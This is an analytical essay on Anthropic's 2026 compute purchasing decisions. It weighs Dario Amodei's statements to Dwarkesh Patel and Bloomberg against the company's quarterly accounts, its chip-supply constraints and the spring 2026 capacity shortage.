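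Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 fit the model fairly well. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. In the prospectus, Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of the compute it had committed to in advance. Revenue grew fourteenfold over that year, while the compute bill nearly quadrupled. Few people planning data centers in 2024 or early 2025 would have assumed so much growth, so Anthropic appears to have profited because it underestimated how fast it would grow.

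The even split between training and inference fits less well. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 27% of the compute bill implied by Zinner's percentage. Kahn's figure for research computing is $9.7 billion, more than that entire bill, so the two reports must define the costs differently. By either report's figures, well over half of the compute spending went to research. Anthropic could devote most of its compute to future models because it earned nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving customers, compared with $3 in the example.

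A growing company can predict its demand perfectly and still lose money. Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and then brings in $4 billion while costing $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. If the company spends $10 billion on the next model in the same year as those sales, it loses $7 billion that year. A loss is a reliable sign of a forecasting error only once training budgets stop multiplying.

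The other exception occurs when a company buys more compute at the last minute. In the model, capacity is fixed for the year, so unexpected demand always raises profit. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's plans, but the company still reported a small operating loss, partly because it paid a premium for extra machines.

Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting profit because it systematically bought too little compute. Amodei said no, and that demand was hard to predict. But the 10th percentile rule does favor buying too little. A company that buys only as much compute as it could pay for in a bad year will usually have more demand than it needs to survive. We should therefore expect the rule to produce regular profits at Anthropic, whether its leaders think powerful AI is one year away or ten.

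### Whether Anthropic could shed the contracts

The argument assumes that Anthropic can't escape its bills when revenue comes late. The contracts with its three large cloud suppliers mostly support this, since Anthropic can't end them on the grounds that demand has fallen. Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so if a data center opens a year late, the bill also comes a year late. This protects Anthropic when capacity and demand are both delayed, but not when capacity arrives on time and demand is late.

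Anthropic might persuade a supplier to change the terms. Several of the companies it pays are also its shareholders or lenders, as Zinner points out, so if it failed they would lose their investments or loans as well as the payments it owed them. A supplier owed $30 billion by a company that can pay $15 billion usually does better by spreading out the payments than by forcing a bankruptcy. Google and Amazon could wait, but a younger supplier that had borrowed against Anthropic's promise to pay might not be able to, because it would have its own lenders to repay.

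Suppliers would probably want shares or control over future purchases in exchange for their patience. Anthropic's founders might end up with a much smaller stake, with Google and Amazon owning most of the company. Claude would still run and the suppliers could tolerate that result, but it could be nearly as bad as bankruptcy for Amodei. He therefore has reason to keep compute commitments well below the level that would bankrupt the company.

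An AI company with too much compute can also sell its unused capacity. In the spring of 2026 it would have had at least one eager customer in Anthropic, which rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Memphis within weeks of running short. Rao said that Anthropic was looking for near-term compute wherever it could find it, and that it could deploy almost any type of chip quickly.

Resale would be much harder in the situation that worries Amodei. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, OpenAI would need the machines and might well rent them. But if powerful AI arrived late for everyone, or customers everywhere were slow to pay for it, all the AI companies would have spare capacity at the same time. The resale value in the newsvendor formula would therefore drop just when Anthropic needed it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* warns that such a glut could also set off market corrections and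 financial stress.

Amodei's remark about hedges has become slightly less true since he made it. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, announced plans for futures on the hourly rental price of two Nvidia chips, to start in October if regulators agreed. Anthropic could sell these futures to guard against having too much compute, and collect money if rental prices fell. That would protect the resale value of its machines, but not its sales of Claude. Each contract covers one chip's rent for a month, so hedging a $1 trillion bill would take an enormous number of contracts and buyers for all of them.

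### Whether new investment could cover a lost year

Investors could in principle fund Anthropic through a delay, as they funded it through its early losses. Its share sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News. Before that sale, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it on hand.

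These sums are far too small to cover the $900 billion shortfall in the trillion-dollar example, which is eleven times the largest share sale ever held and six times everything Anthropic had raised before that sale. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the shortfall would be 60% of the company's value. Even the $609 billion needed if growth resumed on schedule would be about 40%. Investors would no longer value the company at $1.5 trillion after a missed year and with four more years of trillion-dollar bills to come. If the valuation fell by half, to $750 billion, the shortfall would exceed it.

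The answer changes for an order of $300 billion a year, the smaller figure Amodei mentioned to Patel. If the tenfold curve slipped by a year, revenue of $100 billion would leave about $67 billion for compute after other costs. The gap would be $233 billion in the first year if revenue stayed flat, and would peak at about $95 billion if tenfold growth resumed. After its share sale, Anthropic had roughly $228 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the gap if growth resumed but about $5 billion too little for even one year of flat revenue.

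Amodei didn't have that money when he decided on the order, and he could not have counted on getting it. Investors paid a record price in November 2026 because revenue had grown so quickly. A ruin constraint is meant for a scenario in which revenue has grown slowly and investors, lenders and possible tenants of the idle machines have all seen the same disappointing figures. A careful planner would count the cash in the bank and only a small part of what a boom might bring in.

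One lost year looks survivable at the scale on which Anthropic has actually bought compute. According to EconoTimes' account of the filing, $70.7 billion is due by September 2027. That is about a fourteenth of the annual bill in the trillion-dollar example, and the proceeds of the share sale alone would cover it. The risk of bankruptcy is therefore a very convincing argument against buying $1 trillion of compute a year, but a much weaker one against buying 50% more than Anthropic did. A larger order might have passed the company's test too, depending on the revenue it expected in its 10th percentile scenario, but Amodei didn't give either interviewer that number.

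## Whether restraint contradicts the forecast

The risk of bankruptcy explains why Anthropic did not order $1 trillion of compute a year, but Patel still thought Amodei's purchases did not fit the dates in Amodei's forecast. Amodei gave three other reasons for restraint: customers take time to pay for new abilities, the world can't make enough chips, and extra research compute brings smaller and smaller gains.

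### The charge of inconsistency

Patel estimated that employers pay people about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would be worth trillions. Amodei expected such AI within one to three years, and data centers take one to two years to build. Patel argued that anyone who believed this should already have been buying the largest data centers available. Anthropic was instead making moderate purchases and presenting them as responsible. Patel thought such purchases would make sense for someone who expected to wait ten years for trillions in revenue.

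Patel objected that Amodei's statements about when powerful AI would arrive were inconsistent with his statements about compute. Some listeners thought Patel was urging Anthropic to gamble, but he explained in March 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that this wasn't his point. He did not himself claim that powerful AI was two years away.

Anthropic was restrained only relative to its rivals. At the time of the interview, it reportedly planned at least 10 gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025 alone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's spending was somewhat lower than some rivals' but comparable to that of the biggest.

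Amodei can answer Patel by describing a reasonable, coherent set of beliefs that leads to both early dates for powerful AI and moderate compute purchases. If a company plans for its 10th percentile scenario, a chance of slightly more than one in ten that revenue will stay low for several years is enough to justify moderate purchases. Amodei's answer therefore depends on whether he has good reason to doubt revenue growth that much, given how confident he is about the technology.

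### How quickly customers pay for new abilities

Amodei's main reason for restraint is the lag between powerful AI arriving and its uses spreading, which he put at one or two years, or at a stretch five. An AI might work out how to cure a disease, but a company would still have to test the drug, manufacture it and get it approved. He said COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine became available. He called polio the most difficult case and expected most uses of AI to spread faster.

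He also cited evidence from Anthropic's own sales. Claude Code is very easy for a programmer to set up, yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the cost and explain the plan to managers two levels below them. He said Anthropic was doing everything it could to make revenue grow 20- or 30-fold a year instead of tenfold.

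Patel replied that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people use slow adoption as an excuse for models that aren't good enough. He argued that companies regularly go to the trouble of hiring people because people are useful, and that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee. It can read a company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they learn, and an employer who likes one copy can hire a thousand more.

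In his comparison, Patel probably underrates how well companies know how to hire people. They have contracts, payroll systems and managers for human staff, and are only starting to build the equivalents for AI. But companies have to do much of that work only once. A company that has approved Claude can switch to a better version much faster than it approved the first one, so the lag should be shorter for existing customers.

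Anthropic's sales support this. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, so they had evidently found more uses for Claude within months. A five-year lag would have to come from work that today's customers can't easily hand over to it, such as medicine, construction and other work that depends on regulators and physical equipment.

Most companies may still be at an early stage of adopting AI. Messer (2026) writes in *Collective[i] cofounder*, a commentary for Fortune, that 76% of executives think their companies are leaders in AI, but only 10% are. Messer's company sells AI to businesses, so he has a reason to tell executives that they are behind. If he is roughly right, AI revenue could grow for years even if the models don't improve.

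In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more generally that the speed of change will depend more on people and organizations than on the models, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They criticize AI chief executives for overlooking this, citing the prediction of a century's progress in a few years in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. But Amodei relied on the same obstacles they describe in his answer to Patel.

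If Kapoor and colleagues are right, Anthropic's restraint would make sense even for someone certain that powerful AI will arrive in 2027. They may also expect a much longer lag than Amodei does. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. But they don't treat the lag as fixed. In medicine, for example, they ask whether regulators could change how they work and whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing.

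Fields that are slow to adopt AI need not delay the first trillions in revenue for long. Revenue of $2 trillion is 4% of Patel's $50 trillion in wages, and software, finance and office work account for a far larger share. But if customers paid a fifth of a human wage for the same work, AI would have to take over $10 trillion of human work, or 20% of all wages, to earn $2 trillion. Slow institutions could then plausibly delay that revenue by more than two years.

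### Putting the geniuses to work in-house

Patel responded to the diffusion lag argument by saying that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research for Anthropic. He said he would "happily buy" $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. Clinical trials would cause some delay, but he pointed out that most fail because the drug doesn't work, and better scientists would choose better drugs.

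Amodei agreed that trials would go faster, though not infinitely fast. He then discussed the returns on extra compute and the danger of bankruptcy, without explaining why an AI company couldn't use the geniuses itself.

Patel's answer fits AI research best, because Anthropic can give its own researchers a new model on the day it is ready. Amodei estimated in the same interview that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Open-ended research is harder for AI than coding. Kapoor and colleagues report that, in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. But powerful AI would, by definition, be able to do this work.

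Anthropic would also need a business that brings in cash quickly, because better models don't cover electricity bills until they lead to sales. Financial trading is one candidate. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview that the trading firm Jane Street earns far more from using AI models than Anthropic earns in profit from selling them (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). An AI company with a country of geniuses could trade for itself, although it would need capital and market data, and its profits would shrink as other firms did the same.

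In-house use could therefore shorten the lag considerably, which weakens Amodei's main reason for restraint. But Anthropic has to sign its contracts before it has powerful AI. If the technology arrived a year late, Anthropic would still have to pay its bills without having that AI to use. Patel's answer leaves Amodei with one good reason for restraint, doubt about when the technology will arrive, but Amodei says that is the part of the forecast he is more confident about.

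A rough calculation shows how strong doubt about human-level AI must be to explain restraint in buying compute. Patel (2026), in *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x*, estimates that if an H100, an Nvidia chip, could do the work of a human software engineer, it would be worth more than $250,000 a year in rent at today's salaries. That is over 15 times its current rental price. If a buyer pays the current price and the chip turns out to be worthless unless human-level AI arrives, the purchase is still profitable on average when the chance of arrival is above one in 15, or about 7%. If millions of extra engineers cut the chip's value by two-thirds, the chance has to be above 20%.

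Amodei's even odds are far above both figures. A buyer with his beliefs who didn't mind the risk of ruin would have bought much more than Anthropic did, so his defense depends on that risk.

Patel's argument has a weakness that Amodei didn't mention. If powerful AI arrived, the compute Anthropic already had would become much more valuable. In the August interview, Patel guessed that a gigawatt could run about a million AI workers, who would together earn $100 billion a year if each earned $100,000. Anthropic plans to have more than 15 gigawatts in 2028. At that rate, 15 gigawatts of AI workers could earn $1.5 trillion a year, or $750 billion if half of them were doing research.

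Anthropic could earn close to a trillion dollars a year without having ordered a trillion dollars of compute. A company that believed the forecast would still regret every gigawatt it had failed to buy, because each would cost $10–15 billion and earn $100 billion. But if it bought cautiously, it would become very rich if the forecast came true and stay solvent if it didn't. Anthropic's restraint is therefore much easier to reconcile with a sincere belief that powerful AI will arrive early.

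### Diminishing returns to research compute

Amodei's doubt that $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion rests on the logarithmic returns he described to Patel, where each doubling of research compute brings the same gain:

improvement = k × log₂(new compute ÷ old compute)

Raising spending from $50 billion to $70 billion a year gives a gain of 0.49k for an extra $20 billion, where k is the gain from one doubling. Going from $5 billion to $7 billion gives the same gain for an extra $2 billion. Amodei based this relationship on training results, including other companies' published results on math contests, where scores rise by roughly equal amounts each time training grows by the same factor.

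Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion gives 1.74 k, since the extra $700 billion adds fewer than two doublings. Patel objected that a competitor might buy the $1 trillion of compute. Amodei said the industry's compute grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a competitor with 3.3 times as much compute would be about 13 months ahead, which is a large lead when powerful AI may be one to three years away.

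Logarithmic gains in test scores can also coincide with increasingly large gains in revenue. In his August essay, Patel noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year while AI companies' compute grew only threefold. At those rates, revenue grew about 4.3-fold with each doubling of compute. Some of that growth came from better training methods and new uses that customers found for the models. But even if a doubling of compute alone had only doubled revenue, each extra dollar spent on compute would have brought in as much as the one before.

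Anthropic's choices suggest that its returns to research had not fallen very far by 2026. Dylan Patel estimated in August that leading AI companies used about 60% of their compute for research and training. He also estimated that Anthropic earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that served customers, while a megawatt cost $10–15 million. Customers were waiting for capacity, so Anthropic gave up as much as $50 million in sales for each megawatt it kept for research. It must have thought the research was worth roughly that much, at least three times what the megawatt cost, so it had good reason to buy more compute.

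Dylan Patel expects the share of compute that goes to research to keep rising, because companies close to powerful AI would rather build it than pay dividends. In an essay from the same month, Dwarkesh Patel described the opposite trend. He estimated that OpenAI used a quarter of its compute to serve customers in 2024 and probably half or more in 2026, and said the AI companies disliked this. Both agree that the companies want more compute for research than they have.

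Amodei applied his claim about diminishing returns only to companies already spending $50 billion a year on research compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on all compute, or about $40 billion at an annual rate. If 60% of that went to research and training, Anthropic was spending about $24 billion a year on them. The same share of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is $42 billion, still below $50 billion. Diminishing returns may therefore be a reason for restraint from 2028 on, but they can't explain why Anthropic bought so little for 2026.

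### The world's supply of chips

After Amodei said the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, Patel asked why Anthropic wouldn't want it by 2029, the latest date in Amodei's range. If the $10 trillion covered a five-year contract, Anthropic would spend $2 trillion a year, enough to pay for 133 to 200 gigawatts. That would be a large part of the world's AI compute in 2029.

Amodei replied that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this was growing about threefold a year, so it might reach 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year. He told Patel this was exactly the spending Patel thought someone who believed the forecast should expect.

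The table compares his figures with the estimates Dylan Patel gave in August. The world totals for 2026, 2027 and 2029 follow from his yearly additions and his total of just over 200 gigawatts for 2028.

| Year | Amodei's industry figure | Yearly cost at $10–15 billion per gigawatt | Dylan Patel: added that year | Dylan Patel: world total at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion | 30 GW | About 80 GW |
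| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion | 50 GW | About 130 GW |
| 2028 | About 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion | 70 GW | Just over 200 GW |
| 2029 | About 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion | 90–100 GW | About 300 GW |

Amodei was doing the sums in his head, and it isn't clear whether his 300 gigawatts meant new construction in 2029 or everything running by then. Only the second looks possible. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In the March interview, Dylan Patel calculated that making a gigawatt of chips in a year takes about 3.5 of these machines. Building 300 gigawatts in one year would take 1,050, but he expects only about 700 to exist by the end of the decade, and some of those will be needed to make chips for phones and computers. A worldwide total of 300 gigawatts, however, matches Patel's estimate for 2029.

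More spending can't quickly increase this supply. Nvidia earned enough in 2025 to pay for the previous three years of investment by its chipmaker, TSMC, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. But new chip factories take two to three years to build, and ASML's suppliers are slow to expand after living through several booms and busts.

The industry's threefold growth may not last either. Patel's essay divides it into three factors: better chips (1.4x), new factories (1.2x) and production that chipmakers have moved from phones and computers to AI (1.8x). He expects that shift to run out around the end of 2027, when AI will already use 86% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. The other two factors would give growth of only 1.7x a year.

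The chip limit is a good answer to the literal figure of $10 trillion but a weaker defense of Anthropic's own purchases, because one buyer can take a larger share of a fixed supply by outbidding others or ordering earlier. Patel pointed out that the $3–4.5 trillion was for the industry, and Amodei agreed.

Anthropic plans to add 3.6 gigawatts in 2026, 4.5 in 2027 and at least 5.5 in 2028. By Dylan Patel's estimates of the world's new capacity, Anthropic's share would fall from 12% to 9% and then to about 8%. If its total capacity tripled each year from 5 gigawatts in 2026, it would reach 45 in 2028, three times the 15 it has planned. Amodei told Patel that his guess of 10 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2027 or 2028 was too low. The plan for 2028 is consistent with Amodei's claim, but the 9.5 gigawatts planned for 2027 is very close to Patel's guess.

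Anthropic may still order more compute. Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI together to take 40–50% of the new compute in 2027. If they split that evenly, Anthropic would get 10 to 12.5 gigawatts, more than twice what it plans to add.

Lenders may also have limited what Anthropic could buy. The research group Epoch AI explains that lenders have little evidence of how such a young company would handle changes in technology or competition, so they would normally charge it more to borrow. Google and Broadcom have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying, which makes the debt cheaper. Without such guarantees, a chief executive who wanted to bet everything on 2027 might not have found anyone to finance it. Some of Anthropic's restraint may reflect its lenders' doubts more than Amodei's.

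### Trillions before 2030

Patel suggested that Amodei's position was compatible with revenue taking ten years to reach trillions of dollars. Amodei said that this was "just not my view" and predicted trillions before 2030, or in 2030 in the slowest case he thought plausible.

The industry should have enough compute to support $2 trillion in annual revenue. Anthropic earned $1.72 to $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, $2 trillion in revenue would require spending about $1–1.2 trillion a year on compute. That pays for 64 to 116 gigawatts, well below the 300 that Dylan Patel's figures imply for 2029.

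Anthropic's own compute contracts would not be enough for it to earn a large share of the $2 trillion. To earn a third, it would need $320–390 billion of compute a year, about three times the average it has committed to from late 2027 to 2030. Because lead times are one to two years, it would have to order most of the additional compute by the end of 2028. If it doesn't, either Amodei will have become less confident in the prediction or he will expect other companies to earn most of the money.

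### A limit on the lag

The diffusion lag makes the forecast hard to test with revenue. If powerful AI can exist for any length of time before customers pay for it, then even very low revenue can't prove that it hasn't arrived. Revenue can test the forecast only if the lag has a maximum. If trillions in revenue must follow within L years of powerful AI, and they haven't appeared by a certain date, then powerful AI did not exist L years before that date.

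Amodei guessed that powerful AI might make revenue grow threefold to tenfold a year. At threefold growth, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI would rise from roughly $130 billion to $2 trillion in 2.5 years, the most time his estimates would allow. At tenfold growth, it would take 1.2 years.

A five-year lag would require revenue growth of only 73% a year. Even in its disappointing third quarter of 2026, Anthropic grew at a pace of 4.6-fold a year without powerful AI. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, but anyone who defends a five-year lag still has to explain why revenue would grow more slowly with powerful AI than it did with the less valuable coding tools that came before it.

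The table shows when trillions in revenue should appear if powerful AI arrives by each of the dates Amodei or Anthropic has given.

| Powerful AI arrives by | One-year lag | 2.5-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | March 2028 | September 2029 | March 2032 |
| February 2029 | February 2030 | August 2031 | February 2034 |
| February 2036 | February 2037 | August 2038 | February 2041 |

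If the lag is at most 2.5 years, Amodei's prediction for 2030 is a fair test of the March 2025 forecast. Industry revenue still well under $1 trillion at the end of 2029 would mean that powerful AI had not arrived by early 2027. If the lag could be as long as five years, the same revenue would show only that powerful AI did not exist at the end of 2024, which is already known.

AI companies could also lengthen the lag themselves. Dylan Patel pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, partly for safety reasons. A long delay between finishing a model and selling it would have to be added to every date in the table. The companies could meanwhile use the model for their own research, as Patel suggested, and revenue would then be a poor guide to what their best models could do.

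If a country of geniuses would be as obvious as Amodei thinks, people may not need to wait for the revenue to check the March 2025 forecast. They could look in the spring of 2027 at whether any AI system meets his six conditions. They could then measure how long revenue lags behind the first appearance of such a system.

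## The 2026 compute shortage and what it cost

In early 2026, Anthropic did not have enough compute to meet demand for Claude. It had bought only as much as Amodei thought it could afford in a bad scenario, and then it had an extremely good quarter. It limited customers' use, had frequent outages and rented machines at a premium, so its accounts for the year give a rough estimate of what buying too little compute cost.

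### The tenfold plan

Amodei explained the shortage on May 6, 2026, at Code with Claude, Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco. He said that revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown 80-fold a year, "if you were to annualize it", and that Anthropic had difficulties with compute because it had planned for "anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x". Anthropic published the recording as *A conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), and the website CEOInterviews transcribed the passage in *Dario Amodei on company growth*. Amodei repeated the explanation to Bloomberg in June, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

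The top of Anthropic's plan was tenfold annual growth, which means multiplying revenue by 1.78 each quarter. Anthropic multiplied it by about three, so after one quarter its revenue was roughly 70% above the top of the plan. VentureBeat wrote that this pace beat the company's forecasts by a factor of eight, but the gap would have grown that large only if the pace had lasted a year.

Anthropic had planned for at most tenfold growth. The $20 billion or $50 billion of revenue that Amodei had mentioned in December meant only two- to fivefold growth.

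Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic had planned for compute to grow tenfold a year. But earlier in the same interview he said compute might triple or quadruple in a year, and the company's compute bill had nearly quadrupled. The tenfold figure probably refers to the upper end of the revenue plan rather than to the machines on order.

### Limits, outages and a rented data center

In March, Anthropic began rationing Claude usage by making users' allowances, which renew every five hours, run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The change applied to the free, Pro and Max plans. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on March 27 that an employee had announced it in a thread on X after days of complaints. The employee estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they previously would not have, mostly on the Pro plan, and that only about 2% of subscribers to the largest Max plan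 would notice a difference.

These limits cost Anthropic little revenue at first. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so their extra use takes up compute without adding revenue, while most business customers pay for what they use. Rationing subscribers at the busiest hours left more compute for the customers whose use earned the most. But some subscribers said publicly that they were canceling.

Claude was also often unavailable. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), the service that software companies use to build on Claude was available 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April. The institute calls this level of disruption, about 20 hours in total, substandard for business software. The analytics firm Ookla counted days on which users reported more than ten times as many problems as usual. It found 51 such days across four major AI apps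 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. The count probably exaggerates Claude's share somewhat, because an app that gains users quickly also gets more reports.

Anthropic admitted in April that its growth had put an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and made Claude less reliable, especially at peak hours. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three software bugs, separate from the shortage, had also impaired Claude Code since March 4. Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, and the company could not at first reproduce the problem users complained about.

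In May, Anthropic eased its shortage with a deal to use SpaceX's Colossus 1, which was already running. Most of the capacity Anthropic had already ordered was not due until late 2026 or early 2027, according to VentureBeat. Elon Musk, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, said SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had moved its training to a newer site. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the company would have the capacity within the month. On the day of that announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans and ended Claude Code's peak-hour limit reductions for Pro and Max subscribers.

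The peak-hour limits on Claude Code had lasted about six weeks. Amodei told Bloomberg that a company with enough demand can always get compute, though "it might just take a month or two". Anthropic's experience supports this, but the company was lucky that a competitor had a large data center to spare. The wait could have been much longer in a year when AI companies were short of machines.

Reliability improved after the new capacity arrived. On June 10, Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that the Claude website had been available 98.82% of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 25 hours of downtime. On August 26, it reported 99.36%, or about 14 hours. The improvement suggests that the shortage caused a large part of the spring's outages, although fixing bugs would also have helped. Claude was still less reliable than ChatGPT, its main rival. When Notebookcheck compared the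 two companies' status pages, Claude's website stood at 99.4% and ChatGPT at 99.64%, or about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT.

### The quarterly accounts

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and losses in the quarters before and after it. Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, so the first quarter's loss was about $1.67 billion. The table's compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from compute's reported share of revenue.

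| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 | $1.67 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $974 million profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $567 million loss |

The second quarter fits Amodei's simplified model, in which a company profits when it has underestimated demand. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic reportedly expected a profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. It beat the revenue figure by about $655 million and the profit figure by $415 million. About 63 cents of each dollar of revenue above the projection became profit, close to the 67 cents that would have resulted if the compute bill had stayed fixed and other costs had taken their usual third of revenue.

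The first quarter fits less well, because Anthropic lost money while demand was exceeding its plans. But run-rate revenue rose from $19 billion in March to more than $30 billion in early April, so most of the extra income appeared in the second quarter's accounts.

In the third quarter, operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to two items, which Rijo quotes from the November 2 amendment. One was "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments", which cost significantly more than similar compute on multi-year contracts. The other was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation matching program. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that staff costs fell slightly.

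The donation charge had nothing to do with compute, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted profit, which excludes donations and stock-based pay, rose slightly from the second quarter, but it fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, largely because of the expensive compute. This fall in margin measures the shortage's cost better than the swing from profit to loss does.

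Dina cites TechCrunch's view that deals with smaller cloud providers such as Nscale weakened the margin. The SpaceX deal probably weakened it more, since Nscale was still looking for financing in November. At $1.25 billion a month, the original SpaceX agreement would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, which is three-quarters of the short-term total if Anthropic counts a contract with 90 days' notice as short-term.

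Amodei's model leaves out this kind of last-minute purchase, which makes unexpected demand less profitable. Suppose Anthropic earns $3 for each dollar's worth of compute that serves customers, as in his example, but must pay $1.50 for that compute at short notice. It makes $1.50 on those sales, half of the $3 it would have made by taking machines from training.

### The price of waiting

The $5.0 billion is the whole bill for short-term compute, and Anthropic did not say how much of it was a premium over long-contract prices. The fall in revenue per dollar of compute allows a rough estimate. If Anthropic had still earned $2.08 per dollar of compute, its third-quarter revenue would have required $8.15 billion of compute, $1.75 billion less than it spent. Price cuts explain some of the fall, and adjusting for them lowers the estimate to about $1.5 billion. On these figures, Anthropic paid roughly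 40–55% more for short-term compute than it would have under long contracts. The estimate would be too high if Anthropic moved more compute into research, which brings in no revenue at first.

Lost sales are harder to measure. If revenue had grown 14% a month in August and September, as it did in October, Anthropic would have taken in about $1.7 billion more. That is roughly the upper limit on sales lost to the shortage in those two months, because competition and summer vacations probably explain part of the slowdown. The premium and the lost revenue together come to at most about $3.5 billion, or 2% of the cash and credit Anthropic had at the end of September. This total excludes sales lost in the spring, customers who will not return and research that Anthropic had to postpone.

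Amodei told Bloomberg that planning for 80-fold growth "would not have been rational", and the arithmetic supports him. Revenue would have had to grow from $9 billion to $720 billion, which would take about $346 billion of compute a year at the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue. If Anthropic had committed to that much compute and revenue had grown only tenfold, to $90 billion, it would have had about $60 billion left to pay for it after other costs. The one-year shortfall of $286 billion would have been more than 80 times the estimated cost of the compute shortage.

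But Anthropic could have avoided the shortage without planning for 80-fold growth. In the third quarter it rented short-term compute at an annual rate of $20 billion. If the premium was $1.75 billion a quarter, the same machines would have cost $13 billion a year under long contracts. Ordering them in advance would have saved $7 billion a year if customers came and wasted up to $13 billion a year if they didn't. A risk-neutral buyer should have ordered them if the chance of needing them was above 65%. Counting lost sales would lower that threshold, and a five-year contract could raise it, since the machines might sit idle for more than a year.

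The larger order would have hurt Anthropic in the bad scenario but would not clearly have ruined it. Anthropic's other compute cost about $20 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, so the larger order would have brought the total to $33 billion. With revenue of $50 billion, the higher of Amodei's two figures for 2026, Anthropic would have had just enough to pay this after other costs. With revenue of $20 billion, it would have been short by $20 billion a year, compared with $7 billion without the extra machines. It would have had to raise the difference from disappointed investors, but that is far less than the hundreds of billions in Amodei's examples of ruin.

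GeekWire reports that in April OpenAI called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep". Yet despite far larger plans for compute, OpenAI was reportedly missing its own revenue targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI despite its shortage, and passed it in business customers in April, while the peak-hour limits were in force. This makes Anthropic's caution look wise, but the caution was designed for bad years, and a good year doesn't test it.

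### What Anthropic failed to foresee

The tenfold plan was about how much customers would spend, so it shows that Anthropic was cautious about demand, but not what its leaders believed about the technology.

The spring shortage is also weak evidence about the March 2025 forecast, because Anthropic had to order capacity for March 2026 between September 2024 and March 2025, mostly before it published the forecast. The August 2026 shortage is better evidence, because Anthropic would have ordered capacity for that month between February and August 2025, mostly after the forecast was published.

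A critic can reply that a company sure of its forecast would have expected the demand. If AI was going to surpass Nobel Prize winners by early 2027, the models of early 2026 should already have been very valuable, especially for programming. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and he said at the May conference that software engineers are "the ones who are fastest to adopt new technology", so slow adoption can't explain why Anthropic underestimated sales of its coding tools.

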